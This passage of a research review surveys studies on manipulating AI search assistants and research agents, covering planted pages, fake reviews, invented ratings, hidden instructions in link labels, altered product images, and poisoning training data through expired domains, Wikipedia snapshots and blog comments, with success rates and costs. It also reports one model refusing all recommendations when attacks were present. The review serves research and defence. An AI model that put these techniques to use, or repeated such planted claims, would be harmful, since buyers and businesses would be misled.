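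2. Manipulation will settle on trusted hosts, as much search spam did. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) cites a finding that about 30% of citations in AI answers to political questions went to user-generated content, although the share for product questions may be different.
3. Formats will change when platforms enforce their rules, but the coordination behind them will persist. An agency can turn a listicle into a page of questions and answers in minutes. It would need much longer to find new clients and build up new accounts.
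4. Little-covered companies, products and people will be the most exposed. Questions about them are often data voids. This prediction concerns how easily an answer changes. Most of the money may still go into popular categories, because few people ask about an obscure brand.
5. Measures against accounts and money will outlast text filters. A seller can get past a filter by rewording the text, whereas losing accounts or an agency makes every later page more expensive. Where the product is legal, the payments to target would be the fees for placements.

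### Where the analogy may fail

AI answers have no visible ranking. The owner of a page ranked eleventh on Google can see that it is close to the first page of results and can study the ten pages above it. A seller missing from an AI answer learns only which few pages the system cited, which makes it harder to copy the winners. Changing the page may also do little. Chen and Koudas found that which pages ChatGPT's search retrieved explained 32% of the variation in citations, while the pages' properties explained 2.8%. If sellers can't tell what works, they may waste money or give up, and the move toward the cheapest signal would be slower than it was in search.

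The answers also vary from one run to the next, so a single check shows very little. If an assistant recommends a brand in half of its answers, a seller would need about 1,600 answers before a change and 1,600 after it to detect a five-percentage-point improvement reliably. Software can collect that many answers cheaply, so the variation is a bigger obstacle for a small shop than for an agency. Ben Basat and colleagues found benefits in random rankings, but they used randomness deliberately to reward pages with broader coverage, which the variation in AI answers doesn't do.

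Because retraining is slow and expensive, text that a seller gets into a model's training data could affect answers for months. But the seller has to wait for the next model, can't easily test the text beforehand, and may never learn whether the developer collected it. Sellers who need sales this quarter will probably prefer pages that an assistant can fetch today.

Lastly, a language model, unlike an early search engine, can detect that a page is a sales pitch or that five reviews make the same odd claim. This could weaken all five predictions, especially the one about little-covered names, if models learn to flag thin evidence. How well they do this depends on the information they have about their sources. In the tests by Metales and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% of the lies when given three copies of a report, and none when a note explained that the copies came from one wire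 story. When the three reports had different wording, it accepted all of the lies without a note and 36% with one. On the open web, an AI system would have to work out without such a note that one agency had written several listicles.

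## Laboratory experiments on the text that models read

A laboratory is the easiest place to test whether a planted page misleads an AI model. Researchers give the model a question and a set of web pages or product descriptions, edit one of them, and check whether the answer changes. Because everything else stays the same, any change beyond the model's normal variation must come from the edit. These experiments measure how likely a page is to change an answer once the model has read it, but not whether a search tool would have found the page.

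### The first experiments

Aggarwal and colleagues, who introduced the term GEO in 2023, collected about 1,000 questions with five web pages each. They rewrote pages in various styles, for instance by adding statistics or quotations, and found that some styles made a page more visible in a model's answer. They measured visibility largely by how many of the answer's words drew on the page. This measure suits an explanation of photosynthesis, but it works less well for product recommendations, because an answer can discuss a product at length and still rank it last.

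Other researchers tried to control recommendations directly. In *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility* (2024), Kumar and Lakkaraju used an open model's internal calculations to find strings of text that made the model list a product first when added to that product's description. In *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines* (2024), Pfrommer and colleagues had another AI model write, test and improve instructions, a method that needed no access to the target model's internals. The instructions also worked on commercial search assistants.

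In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan, Wallace and Klein gave models contradictory sources and found that the models often favored text that closely matched the user's question. Scientific references in a source, which might impress a human reader, made little difference.

In a more realistic test, Nestaas and colleagues put 50 pages about fictitious cameras, books and news on their own website and asked Bing to search it. An instruction in tiny white text raised the rate at which Bing recommended an invented camera from 34% to 59%, about the rate for real cameras from brands such as Nikon. The prisoner's dilemma among sellers also comes from this study.

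These experiments showed that manipulation is possible, but most were too small to measure how often it works. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) point out in *C-SEO Bench* that Kumar and Lakkaraju used ten invented coffee machines and promoted two of them, and that Pfrommer used roughly 1,000 products from only five categories.

### Rewriting an honest description

Puerto and colleagues tested Aggarwal's rewriting styles on more than 1,900 questions and 16,000 documents, covering shopping, video games, books, news, debates and general web questions. They counted a rewrite as an improvement only if the answer cited the document earlier than before. Most styles had almost no effect. Moving a document up the list of documents given to the model helped far more, which supports Google's view that GEO is still SEO.

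*E-GEO* (Bagga, Farias and colleagues, 2025) found small gains from rewriting product listings. The researchers turned posts from a Reddit forum about durable goods into 13,746 shopping questions and paired each with ten Amazon listings. In the main tests, an AI model rewrote one listing for each of 2,000 questions, and five models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick) ranked all ten. The rewriting model had to keep to the facts and was not given the question, which a real seller would not know either.

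When GPT-5 or Claude rewrote the listing after a one-sentence request, the product rose by a little under 0.6 places on average, while GPT-4o-mini's rewrites lowered it by about 0.4. With GPT-4.1 as the writer, eleven of fifteen popular marketing styles did worse than the one-sentence request. An advertising style lowered the product by 1.2 to 2.3 places, depending on which model ranked it.

The researchers then had an AI model revise the fifteen sets of instructions over many rounds, using the rankings as feedback. Most sets improved, and they converged on similar advice: keep the facts, match the words buyers are likely to use, and make the text easy to scan. Even the best set gained only about 0.3 places on average. A seller would apparently gain more from using a better AI model to write the text than from improving the prompt.

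Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-BENCH*, got somewhat better results from rewriting. (Their benchmark has nothing to do with the 2023 set of questions of the same name.) They compared 15 methods on 729 products and other items, mainly using Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and three other rankers. They measured the gain as

$$\text{gain} = \frac{r_{\text{before}} - r_{\text{after}}}{L - 1}$$

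where $r$ is the item's rank and $L$ is the length of the list, so that a rise from last place to first scores 1. The six best rewriting styles gained between 0.08 and 0.125, or about 0.7 to 1.1 places in a list of ten. Adding quotations, references and statistics all helped, although Wan and colleagues had found that models largely ignored such features on contested questions.

Differences between the tests may explain much of the disagreement with Puerto and colleagues. Nimase and colleagues scored one set of manipulated texts twice, first with the evaluation program used by the method's inventors and then with their own. The average gain fell from 0.25 to 0.05. The programs differed in how they formatted the prompt, worded the question and handled the order of the products, and it isn't clear which difference mattered most. Success rates from different experiments are therefore a poor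 guide to which method is stronger.

### Tuning the text against the model

Attackers do much better when they can try a text, see the ranking and try again. The most effective method in Nimase's comparison worked this way. It gained 0.18, or about 1.6 places in a list of ten, and moved 24% of the items into first place. The same AI writer gained only 0.05 with a single attempt.

Optimized strings like those Kumar and Lakkaraju introduced gained at most 0.03, even though the attacker had used the ranking model's own weights to find them. The attacker had tuned them for a different prompt, and they evidently did not transfer to the new one.

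Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, reported much higher success rates. They took 200 products in each of 15 categories, collected ten Amazon search results for each product, and tried to promote the last result by adding text. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok-3 ranked the lists. Without the added text, the last product never reached the top five. With the most effective type of text, it came first 80% of the time and reached the top three 87% of the time.

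One type of text was a fake review, written as if by a customer who had bought the product and compared it with others. Another followed the reasoning of an imaginary shopper. GPT-4o and Claude 4 responded more to the reasoning, and the other two models to the fake reviews. In each case, the researchers had an AI model revise the text until the ranking was close to the one they wanted or the model ran out of attempts.

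They could do this because they had access to the question, the competing products and the model. A seller on the open web has to guess at all three, so 80% is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. A fake review is also false, whereas Bagga's rewriters had to stick to the facts. These two differences probably explain most of the gap between an 80% chance of first place and a rise of 0.6 places.

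### Persuading a model and instructing it

A prompt injection gives the model instructions, whereas persuasion changes the evidence the model uses to answer the user's request. If a web page falsely claims that experts ranked a camera first, the model can do exactly what the user asked and still recommend the wrong camera. A model that ignores every command in a web page may therefore still base its answer on the page's claims.

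In 2024 Nestaas and colleagues found that explicit instructions were the most effective way to manipulate search assistants, though greeting the assistant by name and praising the product was sometimes enough. They also tested plugins, outside services that a model can choose to call. Ordinary praise in a plugin's description had little effect, but wildly exaggerated claims worked without any instruction.

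Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026), in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, compared claims and instructions on newer models. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 for the best restaurants, hotels, vegan pizza and wildlife tours in particular cities, saved the pages the models found, and edited one page in a private copy. Another AI model had up to 20 attempts at using a given technique to get a chosen business ranked first. The claims included invented "editors' top five" lists and fake questions and answers, and the instructions imitated system messages.

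The table gives the average gain on much the same scale as Nimase's, using the best of the 20 attempts.

| Where the attacker put the text | Claims | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Visible page text | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| Link and image labels | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Link and image labels, encoded | 0.50 | 0.38 |

Instructions in the visible text had little effect on Sonnet 5, producing an average gain of 0.04, and the model sometimes warned that a page contained them. Claims in the same place produced an average gain of 0.92. These comparisons cover only two of the questions, so the exact figures could easily change with a larger sample.

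The chosen business reached first place in 62 of the 124 trials, but never in 160 runs with the original pages. The researchers then replayed each successful edit in ten new sessions, and the business came first in 94% of Haiku's answers and 58% of Sonnet's. Only 10% of the trials had succeeded on the first attempt, so an attacker who cannot test a page beforehand would succeed much less often.

One of the successful trials promoted a wildlife-tour operator that Sonnet had originally left out. Praise in the site's link and image labels, which visitors rarely notice, got the operator only an honorable mention. Sonnet had justified its other choices with ratings and review counts, so the attacking model invented a rating of 4.9 from 1,057 reviews. The operator rose to second place, and Sonnet attributed the figures to the operator. When the attacking model repeated the claim in many more links,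 the operator dropped out of the ranking. After the attacking model removed the repetition, the operator came first, and Sonnet now presented the invented figures as fact.

### Recommending products that do not fit

A false claim does more harm when it concerns something the buyer specifically needs. In *SafeGEO*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a misleading page could get a flawed product recommended. They wrote 600 shopping requests with checkable requirements, covering baby monitors, air purifiers, office chairs and three other product types. ChatGPT's shopping mode supplied the candidate products and sources.

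For each request, the researchers chose three products that were not the best match and had GPT-5.5 write truthful and misleading versions of a seller's page for each. The truthful version stated the relevant limitation. Misleading versions might hide it, say that the product met the requirement, or be presented as an independent buyer's guide. All the pages had the same ten-line layout, and the other sources remained truthful. The table shows how often the flawed product reached the model's top three, averaged over eight realistic kinds of misleading page.

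| Model | Truthful page | Misleading page | Misleading page, with an evidence check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3% | 80% | 50% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 8% | 78% | 39% |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 13% | 91% | 73% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which the researchers added as a frontier-scale check, went from 5% to 73%. With misleading pages, the three smaller models' first recommendation failed at least one of the buyer's requirements in 76–91% of cases, up from 17–41%. Their top three still included a best-matching product almost as often as before, because the flawed product mostly appeared alongside the good one, often ranked above it.

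The evidence check in the last column required the model to list the support for each important claim, and any evidence against it, before ranking the products. This helped more than any other change to the prompt, but the flawed product still did far better than it would have with a truthful page. Telling the models to ignore instructions in their sources changed the rate by three points at most, because many of the pages relied on false evidence rather than instructions. Asking for reasons and citations made Qwen and Devstral slightly more likely to recommend the flawed product.

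Wen and colleagues wrote each page to hide a flaw that mattered to a particular buyer. A seller who doesn't know what the buyer asked can't tailor a page so precisely, but many requirements are predictable. For example, anyone who sells a baby monitor knows that parents will ask whether it is secure.

### A clause against questionable content

Bagga and colleagues reached a much more reassuring conclusion. They rewrote 200 listings in each of 14 manipulative styles, including fake awards, invented statistics and hidden instructions. Their ranking prompt told the models to rank products with manipulative descriptions lower and to list any whose descriptions looked questionable. Listings in the styles that the models flagged more often tended to rank worse. GPT-5 and Claude flagged most of the attacks, while Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama missed more.

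The researchers also had an AI model revise four sets of rewriting instructions to raise the listings' rank without getting them flagged. One set called for extreme superlatives. At first, all five ranking models flagged every one of its listings, and GPT-5 ranked the products about four places lower than before. After six rounds of revision, the instructions asked for neutral, factual prose. The models then flagged fewer than 8% of the listings, and GPT-5 ranked the products half a place higher. Bagga and colleagues concluded that products rose because of better content, not manipulation.

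That conclusion seems too strong. The AI model was instructed to avoid flags, so its removal of the superlatives is unsurprising. Plain prose can also be false, and the ranking models had no outside source to check listings against. In Wen's experiment, even a prompt that required clear support for important claims reduced the flawed products' success by only 3 to 15 points.

The clause appears to work against hype and crude tricks, and it takes almost no effort to add. It might do better against Wen's pages than Wen's own prompts did, because Wen and colleagues did not test GPT-5 or Claude, which were the best at spotting manipulation. A fair comparison would give the same models the same misleading pages, with and without the clause.

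### Altered product images

Shopping assistants can also view photos supplied by sellers. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) changed the pixels of product photos so slightly that people still saw the same product. They used publicly available image models, which turn a picture into a list of numbers that represents its content. Software adjusted the photo of a $50 watch until its numbers resembled those for a Rolex. The trick also worked on commercial AI models, apparently because they represent images in a similar way.

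With the original photos, all six models tested, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, preferred a $440 Casio to the $50 watch. With the altered photo, all six chose the $50 watch. Altering a photo could also harm a competitor's product. When the researchers made a photo of an Apple Watch resemble a candy watch, most of the models switched their recommendation to a cheaper Samsung.

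These are individual demonstrations, and the success rates of 22–100% that Zhang and colleagues report come from other attacks, such as making a model misidentify a celebrity. The method is weaker on pictures with prominent text, because the models can read the text. A long answer may also reveal the manipulation by naming the Rolex. But the altered photo contains no instructions or written claims, so a filter that reads only the product's description would miss it.

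### What a fixed set of pages leaves out

Giving the model an edited page directly skips the step where a search system has to find it. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated seven attacks with that step included, using one small model, and found that about a fifth of the edited product pages dropped out of the search results. Pages with crude instructions dropped out most often, apparently because the instructions diluted the text that matched the search, while pages with Jin's fake reviews nearly always stayed in the results.

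Most of these experiments also change one seller's text and leave every rival's text unchanged. The exceptions suggest that this overstates what a seller could expect to gain. Puerto and colleagues found that gains shrank as more documents adopted the same methods. In one of Nestaas's tests, Claude 3 Opus often refused to recommend any product, including those from honest sellers, when several pages contained attacks.

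Results also become outdated quickly. None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026, and several used models that were already old or small. Caville and colleagues found that edits developed against Haiku put the business first in only about 20% of Sonnet's answers. In the one case where they could test the reverse, edits developed against Sonnet worked on Haiku every time. A more capable model may be harder to manipulate, but an attack that succeeds against it could also work on weaker ones. Attackers can use better models too, and in Bagga's tests GPT-5 and Claude wrote more successful listings than GPT-4o-mini did.

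## Tests on working search assistants and research agents

A page planted on the open web will not reach the model if the assistant answers from memory or its search returns other pages. Tests on working systems include these failures, so their success rates are usually lower than those of laboratory tests and are a better guide to what a seller could expect.

### Old search spam against AI search

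Chen and colleagues built a test set called SEO-Bench from 1,000 of the spam sites they had found in Google's results, 200 for each of five techniques, and the search term that had led to each site. They entered every term three times into nine AI search tools: four commercial products (ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Komo) and five open-source programs that they ran themselves. They counted an attack as successful if the answer's references included the spam site.

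Hardly any attacks succeeded. On average, 15.7% failed because the tool did not search at all. When it did search, the results left out the spam site 98.2% of the time. When the results included the site, the answer left it out 85.2% of the time. The share of attacks that got through was therefore

$$(1-0.157)\times(1-0.982)\times(1-0.852)\approx 0.0022$$

or about two in 1,000, which is why the researchers report that the tools blocked 99.78%. The average hides some differences. The same calculation for single products gives 0.6% for Perplexity and 1.6% for Komo, while ChatGPT never cited a spam site.

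ChatGPT's perfect score is less impressive because it didn't run a search for 76% of the terms, which kept out honest pages too. In about three in ten of these cases, it refused on safety grounds, since many of the terms concerned illegal goods. In the rest, it treated the bare keyword as a statement rather than a request to search.

When the tools did search, rewriting the query probably helped keep spam out, because a page fitted to one exact phrase does badly in searches for another. When Chen and colleagues entered the tools' rewritten queries into Google, 98% failed to bring up the original spam site. Even tiny changes in wording cut the spammers' success rate to below 10%.

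However, the test is unfair to Google because every site was chosen for having already reached Google's top 50 for that exact term. If researchers collected 1,000 spam pages that ChatGPT had cited and looked for them on Google, Google might seem very resistant to spam too. It is also much easier to reach the top 50 than to be cited in a short answer. The result shows that spam made for Google rarely carries over to AI search, but it doesn't establish that AI search is harder to manipulate.

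The models were also old. Chen and colleagues used the first version of each commercial product that had full search functions, which meant GPT-4o mini for ChatGPT and Gemini 1.5 for Gemini. Current products may differ in when they search and what they cite.

### Pages made for AI search

The same researchers then built 450 small blog sites to test techniques aimed at AI tools. Each site promoted a different brand of the same type of product. Fifty sites had ordinary text, and another fifty used an older technique, inserting a promotion into a news article. The other 350 tested seven new techniques, with fifty sites for each. The researchers asked each tool ten times to recommend a product.

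Chen and colleagues report that two of the new techniques doubled the rate of manipulation compared with ordinary text. One filled the page with GPT-4o mini's guesses at the queries the tool would write. The other halved the length of paragraphs. Of the test sites that appeared in Perplexity's searches, 28% had short paragraphs, 20% had guessed queries and 7% had ordinary text. None used the news-article trick.

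These are shares of the successful sites, so they show which technique did best but not how often a seller would succeed with it. The researchers had the tools search only the researchers' own domain to keep the fake promotions out of other people's searches, so the test sites had no outside competition. The models behind ChatGPT and Gemini refused to open the sites. The ranking of techniques also varied by tool. In the final answers of Storm, one of the open-source programs, sites with short paragraphs did worse than those with ordinary text.

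Short paragraphs are also hardly an attack, since they break no rule and probably make a seller's page easier to read.

### Research agents that return to the same pages

A research agent splits a question into parts, runs many searches and writes a long report with references. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Tingwei Zhang, Harold Triedman and Vitaly Shmatikov of Cornell Tech found that these searches often lead back to the same few pages, so running many of them may protect users from a single bad page less than they might expect.

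In one test, three open-source agents (STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink), all running on GPT-4o mini, researched 176 questions on 11 topics, including restaurants, antivirus software and how to cancel a Comcast subscription. Between 17% and 23% of the pages they retrieved were user-generated, mostly from Reddit. On at least ten of the 11 topics, each agent retrieved the same user-generated page for more than one question. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for 11 different questions.

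An attacker who knows which user-generated pages keep coming up can add text to one of them, without having to guess the user's question or build a website. For each agent and topic, the researchers chose the user-generated page that came up most often and added about 13 words praising something they had invented. In a Reddit thread about food in Austin, for example, they recommended a Mexican restaurant called Sol Azteca. Co-STORM's report then described the restaurant as highly recommended and cited the thread.

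The researchers' software intercepted the agent's search results and, if they included the chosen page, added the sentence to the short extract shown with it. The researchers did this instead of posting the sentence on Reddit because they considered it unethical to publish false recommendations where real people and search engines would find them. Without publishing the sentence, they could not attack the research agents of OpenAI and Google, which search from the companies' own servers, where outsiders cannot intercept the results.

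The chance that a report names the invented restaurant depends on both the search and the model:

$$P(\text{named}) = P(\text{returned}) \times P(\text{named} \mid \text{returned})$$

The last term is a conditional rate. It counts only the runs in which the search returned the altered extract.

| Agent | Search returned the altered extract | Report named the invention, if returned | Report named the invention, all runs |
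|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| STORM | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 38% | 22% |

The conditional rate of 38–51% measures how readily the agents accept a sentence they have read. A seller would care more about the overall rate, which was 22–37% with one altered page and 33–46% with three.

A real attacker may succeed less often than even the overall rate suggests. The researchers chose which pages to alter by looking at the agents' searches, which an outsider cannot see. They also put the sentence straight into the extract, whereas a search engine might pick different words from a long thread. In a further test, the agents received whole Reddit threads, typically about 1,000 words, with about 130 words of promotion at the end. With up to three threads altered per topic, 18–31% of reports named the invention. A real attacker could do better by getting a comment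 voted to the top, or worse if moderators deleted it.

Some topics were much easier to attack than others, although each had only about 16 questions on average. When the search returned the altered extract, the agents named an invented alternative to AAA, the American roadside-assistance club, in 45–100% of reports. For cryptocurrency investments, the rate was 0–30%. The researchers suspect that the model is more skeptical of unknown coins. For product comparisons, the rate was 14–18%, perhaps because someone who asks which of two vacuum cleaners is better isn't looking for a third option.

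The researchers later tried the attack on 460 questions about supplements adapted from Reddit posts. Co-STORM named a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports. When it retrieved the altered text, it named the compound in 46% of reports, about as often as before, but it retrieved that text for only 22% of the questions. The questions covered many different supplements, so they led to the same page less often. After a draft of the study appeared, moderators of a supplements forum reported similar attempts. The agents could avoid the attack by ignoring all user-generated pages, but this would make their reports somewhat worse.

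### The hot-dog champion

The most realistic way to test an assistant is to publish a page and see whether the assistant repeats it. Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, did this in February 2026 after a tip that AI tools were easy to manipulate, as he explained in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He published a page on his personal website that ranked the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs, with himself first. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), the page took him 20 minutes to write and included an invented championship in South Dakota. Within a day, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the claim, but Anthropic's Claude did not.

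The test shows that several major assistants would present a claim from one unsupported page as fact. But Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that Google's data showed practically no searches on this topic, which made it easy to dominate. The topic was a nearly perfect data void, whereas a supplement maker that ranked its own tablets first would compete with thousands of other pages. Germain was also a real journalist writing about journalists on his own site, which may have made his page more credible than an anonymous one.

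### An invented concept on ten assistants

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) compared a data void with harder subjects in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*. They tested ten assistants, six of them Chinese and four mainly serving English speakers (ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok and Perplexity). After recording which sites each assistant tended to cite, they published articles on nine platforms that the assistants favored and that accepted their posts, including Medium, YouTube and the Chinese sites Zhihu and Sohu.

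The articles covered an invented spacecraft engineering concept called the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", an invented ergonomic keyboard, and a real debate about whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. Each article contained markers, such as made-up statistics and the names of nonexistent institutes. The researchers checked beforehand that the markers did not appear in the assistants' answers or in web searches, so a marker in a later answer almost certainly came from their articles.

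| Subject | Assistants that cited an article within a week | Later answers that cited an article | Later answers that contained a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |
| Real debate | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |

All four of the mainly English assistants cited the concept, but the other subjects mostly failed, as Southern noted in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (2026). The percentages in the table understate the failures because they count an assistant's answers only from the day it first cited an article on that subject, and leave out assistants that never did. Of all 1,004 answers from the week, 17.5% cited an article and 7.5% contained a marker. If the answers were spread evenly over the three subjects, about 39% of those on the concept cited an article, compared with 9% on the keyboard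 and 5% on the debate.

A citation often had little visible effect on the text of an answer. Once Perplexity had started citing the articles on the concept, it did so in 37% of its answers but never repeated a marker. Google AI cited them in 45% and repeated a marker in 6%. By contrast, Grok and Doubao, a Chinese assistant, repeated markers in more than half of their answers. An agency that reports only citations to its client may therefore overstate how much it influenced the answers. But an answer can adopt an article's general claim without any of its markers, so the marker rates probably miss some influence.

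Liu and colleagues repeated the Cactus Gravity Protocol test with ten more invented subjects, including a toy, a snack shop and a theme park, and published three posts on each. At least one assistant cited a post or repeated a marker for nine of the ten subjects, and eight assistants did so for the most successful one. Over a week, 32% of the answers cited a post and 29% contained a marker. The exception was a storage box whose name the assistants seem to have misread. DeepSeek cited none of the ten subjects and had also ignored the original three.

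### Where to publish, and for how long

The choice of platform mattered more than the number of posts. For five obscure travel destinations, Liu and colleagues put one article on a platform that assistants often cited and a matching article on one that they rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited platform always showed up first. The best of the other platforms needed 20 posts before any assistant picked one up, and 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress blog got no citations within a week. A seller's own site can sometimes work, as Germain's did within a day, but his probably had a longer history than a blog set up for an experiment. The platform comparison supports the prediction that manipulators will settle on trusted hosts.

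The researchers tried to open accounts and publish on 22 platforms that the assistants cited. Fifteen had low or medium barriers to both. Reddit was among the harder platforms, because new users need karma (points from other users' votes) and moderators often delete posts. An attack on research agents through Reddit comments would face the same obstacles.

Publishing more articles on a favored platform brought more citations, with diminishing returns. One article on Sohu produced 24 citations across the ten assistants, and twenty articles produced 128. However, the test used a different invented subject for each number of articles, so differences between the subjects may explain some of the increase.

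Liu and colleagues deleted the articles on all three original subjects after 11 days, but Doubao was still citing those on the invented concept when the test ended four days later. A company that gets a false page taken down may therefore have to wait before assistants stop repeating it.

The researchers also tested whether an agency could do this work. Posing as scientists who wanted attention for a publication, they paid one $14 to promote an invented imaging technique. Within 28 minutes the agency had published 13 posts on five platforms. An hour after that, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its invented details. This single purchase, on a subject without competition, shows that such a service can work but not how often it does.

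### Why invented names are the easiest case

Researchers who invent their subjects can tell where a made-up statistic in an answer came from, and they don't harm a real business. But planted articles about an invented subject have very little to compete with, so a search for "Cactus Gravity Protocol" finds almost nothing else.

Most sellers want to reach buyers who have never heard of them, which is much harder. *The Discovery Gap* (2026) measured the difference for startups listed on Product Hunt, a website where companies present new products. When a question named the startup, the model behind ChatGPT recognized it 99% of the time and Perplexity 94% of the time. When a question only described what the buyer needed, they named the startup in 3% and 8% of answers, respectively. The model behind ChatGPT had no web search in this test and may have guessed some descriptions from the names,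 so 99% could be too high. The test took place in December 2025 and used models that are now old. Even so, whether an assistant recognizes a product by name is a poor guide to whether it will recommend that product.

The easy case can still be profitable, for example when a buyer sees an advertisement for a new liver supplement and asks an assistant whether that brand is safe.

### Subjects with plenty of coverage

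Of the subjects in these live tests, the debate about junior programmers used by Liu and colleagues comes closest to being well covered. Only three of the 85 answers they counted contained one of their invented details. They caution that the subjects also differed in other ways, including the kind of question asked, so competition from existing material may not be the only reason for the weak result.

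Getting an extra name into a well-covered category seems easier than changing the answer to a disputed question. Austin has many real Mexican restaurants with plenty of reviews, and Co-STORM still included Sol Azteca. Adding a name to a list doesn't contradict any other source. To make an assistant report that an established restaurant has closed, an attacker would have to contradict the restaurant's own website and its recent reviews. None of these studies tried this on the live web, where it could have harmed a real business.

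Pranksters have been less careful. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit community, r/poison, with 46,000 followers, and reports that such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. This is one anecdote about one product. Although Trump is one of the most written-about people, very few honest pages would mention him and rabies together, so a search for both may have hit a data void. A well-known company could be exposed in the same way to a strange rumor that no reliable source has denied.

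## Experiments on planting preferences in training data

Text planted in training data could matter even for assistants that can search the web, because they may often skip the search for short questions about brands. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 to recommend a brand in 42 categories with web search available, and the model never searched.

To plant a preference, a seller has to get text into the training data, and that text has to change the finished model. Developers usually train a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. In post-training, the developer uses smaller, more carefully chosen sets of examples to teach it to answer questions helpfully and safely. Someone who publishes on the web may get text into the pretraining data, but usually not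 into the post-training examples.

### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that tampering with well-known training collections could be cheap. Some image collections are only lists of web addresses with captions, and everyone who uses the list must download the pictures themselves. If a domain name on the list has expired, anyone can buy it and supply different pictures. For $60 a year, a buyer could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million. The researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten collections and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads they could have altered.

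Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way, because developers train on periodic snapshots of the site. Volunteers usually remove a malicious edit quickly, but if it is live when the article is copied, it stays in the snapshot. The snapshot program copied articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so an attacker could predict to within about an hour when it would reach a given article. Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits could have got into the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. They made no edits themselves, and Wikipedia would probably have blocked anyone who tried this on a large scale.

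The possible effect of such edits depends on Wikipedia's share of the training data, and estimates of that share vary widely. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) puts it at 4.3% of one open collection. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a newer collection. A seller would also care about only a handful of articles, such as those on its own and competing products, so even perfectly timed edits would add very little text.

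### From a blog comment to a training set

Graf and colleagues studied public comments, a route that reaches far more of the web and that spammers were already using to post links twenty years ago. A comment has to get through three steps.

1. The page must have comments. The researchers examined 181,857 pages from a late-2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on, and found comments on 3.4%.
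2. The comment must still be there after software reduces the page to plain text, which removes menus and other clutter. The researchers replaced real comments in saved pages with short questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words, and 71.9% remained.
3. The page must pass the developer's filters. Simple rules on matters such as length and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages. A check for English kept 40.4% of those, and a quality filter kept 47.1% of the rest, so about 5.5% passed all three.

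The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training set is therefore

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or about 0.13%. To get 250 comments into the set, a number that comes from research on hidden triggers, a spammer would have to try about 250/0.0013, or roughly 190,000 pages.

About 184,000 of those pages have no comments, and software can skip them, so the spammer would need to post only about 6,300 comments. The guest account that promoted Eliminalia's fake news sites posted more than that within hours, though all on one message board.

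The real effort would probably be greater. In a larger count by Graf and colleagues, only 23% of pages with comments accepted them from people without an account, so a spammer limited to those pages would have to look through about 840,000 pages to find enough. The researchers posted only on their own test sites, so the estimate also leaves out spam filters and moderators. It assumes that the archive copies the page after the comment appears. Commercial developers may also use different filters from the Dolma 3 filters the researchers tested.

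Better writing doesn't seem to help comments get past the filters much. When GPT-4.1 revised comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had passed, the success rate did not rise significantly. This is probably because the filters judge whole pages, and a short comment can do little for a page that would fail anyway. Pages with their original comments passed only slightly more often, at 7.2%.

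A spammer would have to comment on every page that has comments to reach 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents. Graf and colleagues point out that this would be more than Wikipedia's share, but each comment is only a small part of its page. If the average page had 750 words, the comments would make up about 0.0065% of Common Crawl's text.

### Why advertisements fail

Text in advertisements almost never reaches the training data, although buying them looks like an easier way to put text on thousands of websites. Common Crawl saves a page's code without running its scripts, and an automated auction fills the advertising space only when somebody opens the page in a browser. Graf and colleagues found more than a million advertising slots in the archive. About 93% were empty placeholders, and none contained a text advertisement.

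Some crawlers do run a page's scripts, so the researchers opened 10,000 of the pages in an automated browser. Most of the slots now filled, but 76% of them held a frame from another website, and a frame's contents do not become part of the page's own text. About 6% of the slots had readable text, but it consisted only of topic links that Google had generated and stray pieces of code.

Graf and colleagues left out sponsored articles, which a publisher adds to its site like any other article. Nothing technical keeps them out of a training set, so a seller who wants to influence future models would do better to buy a sponsored article than a banner ad.

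### A hidden trigger is not an opinion

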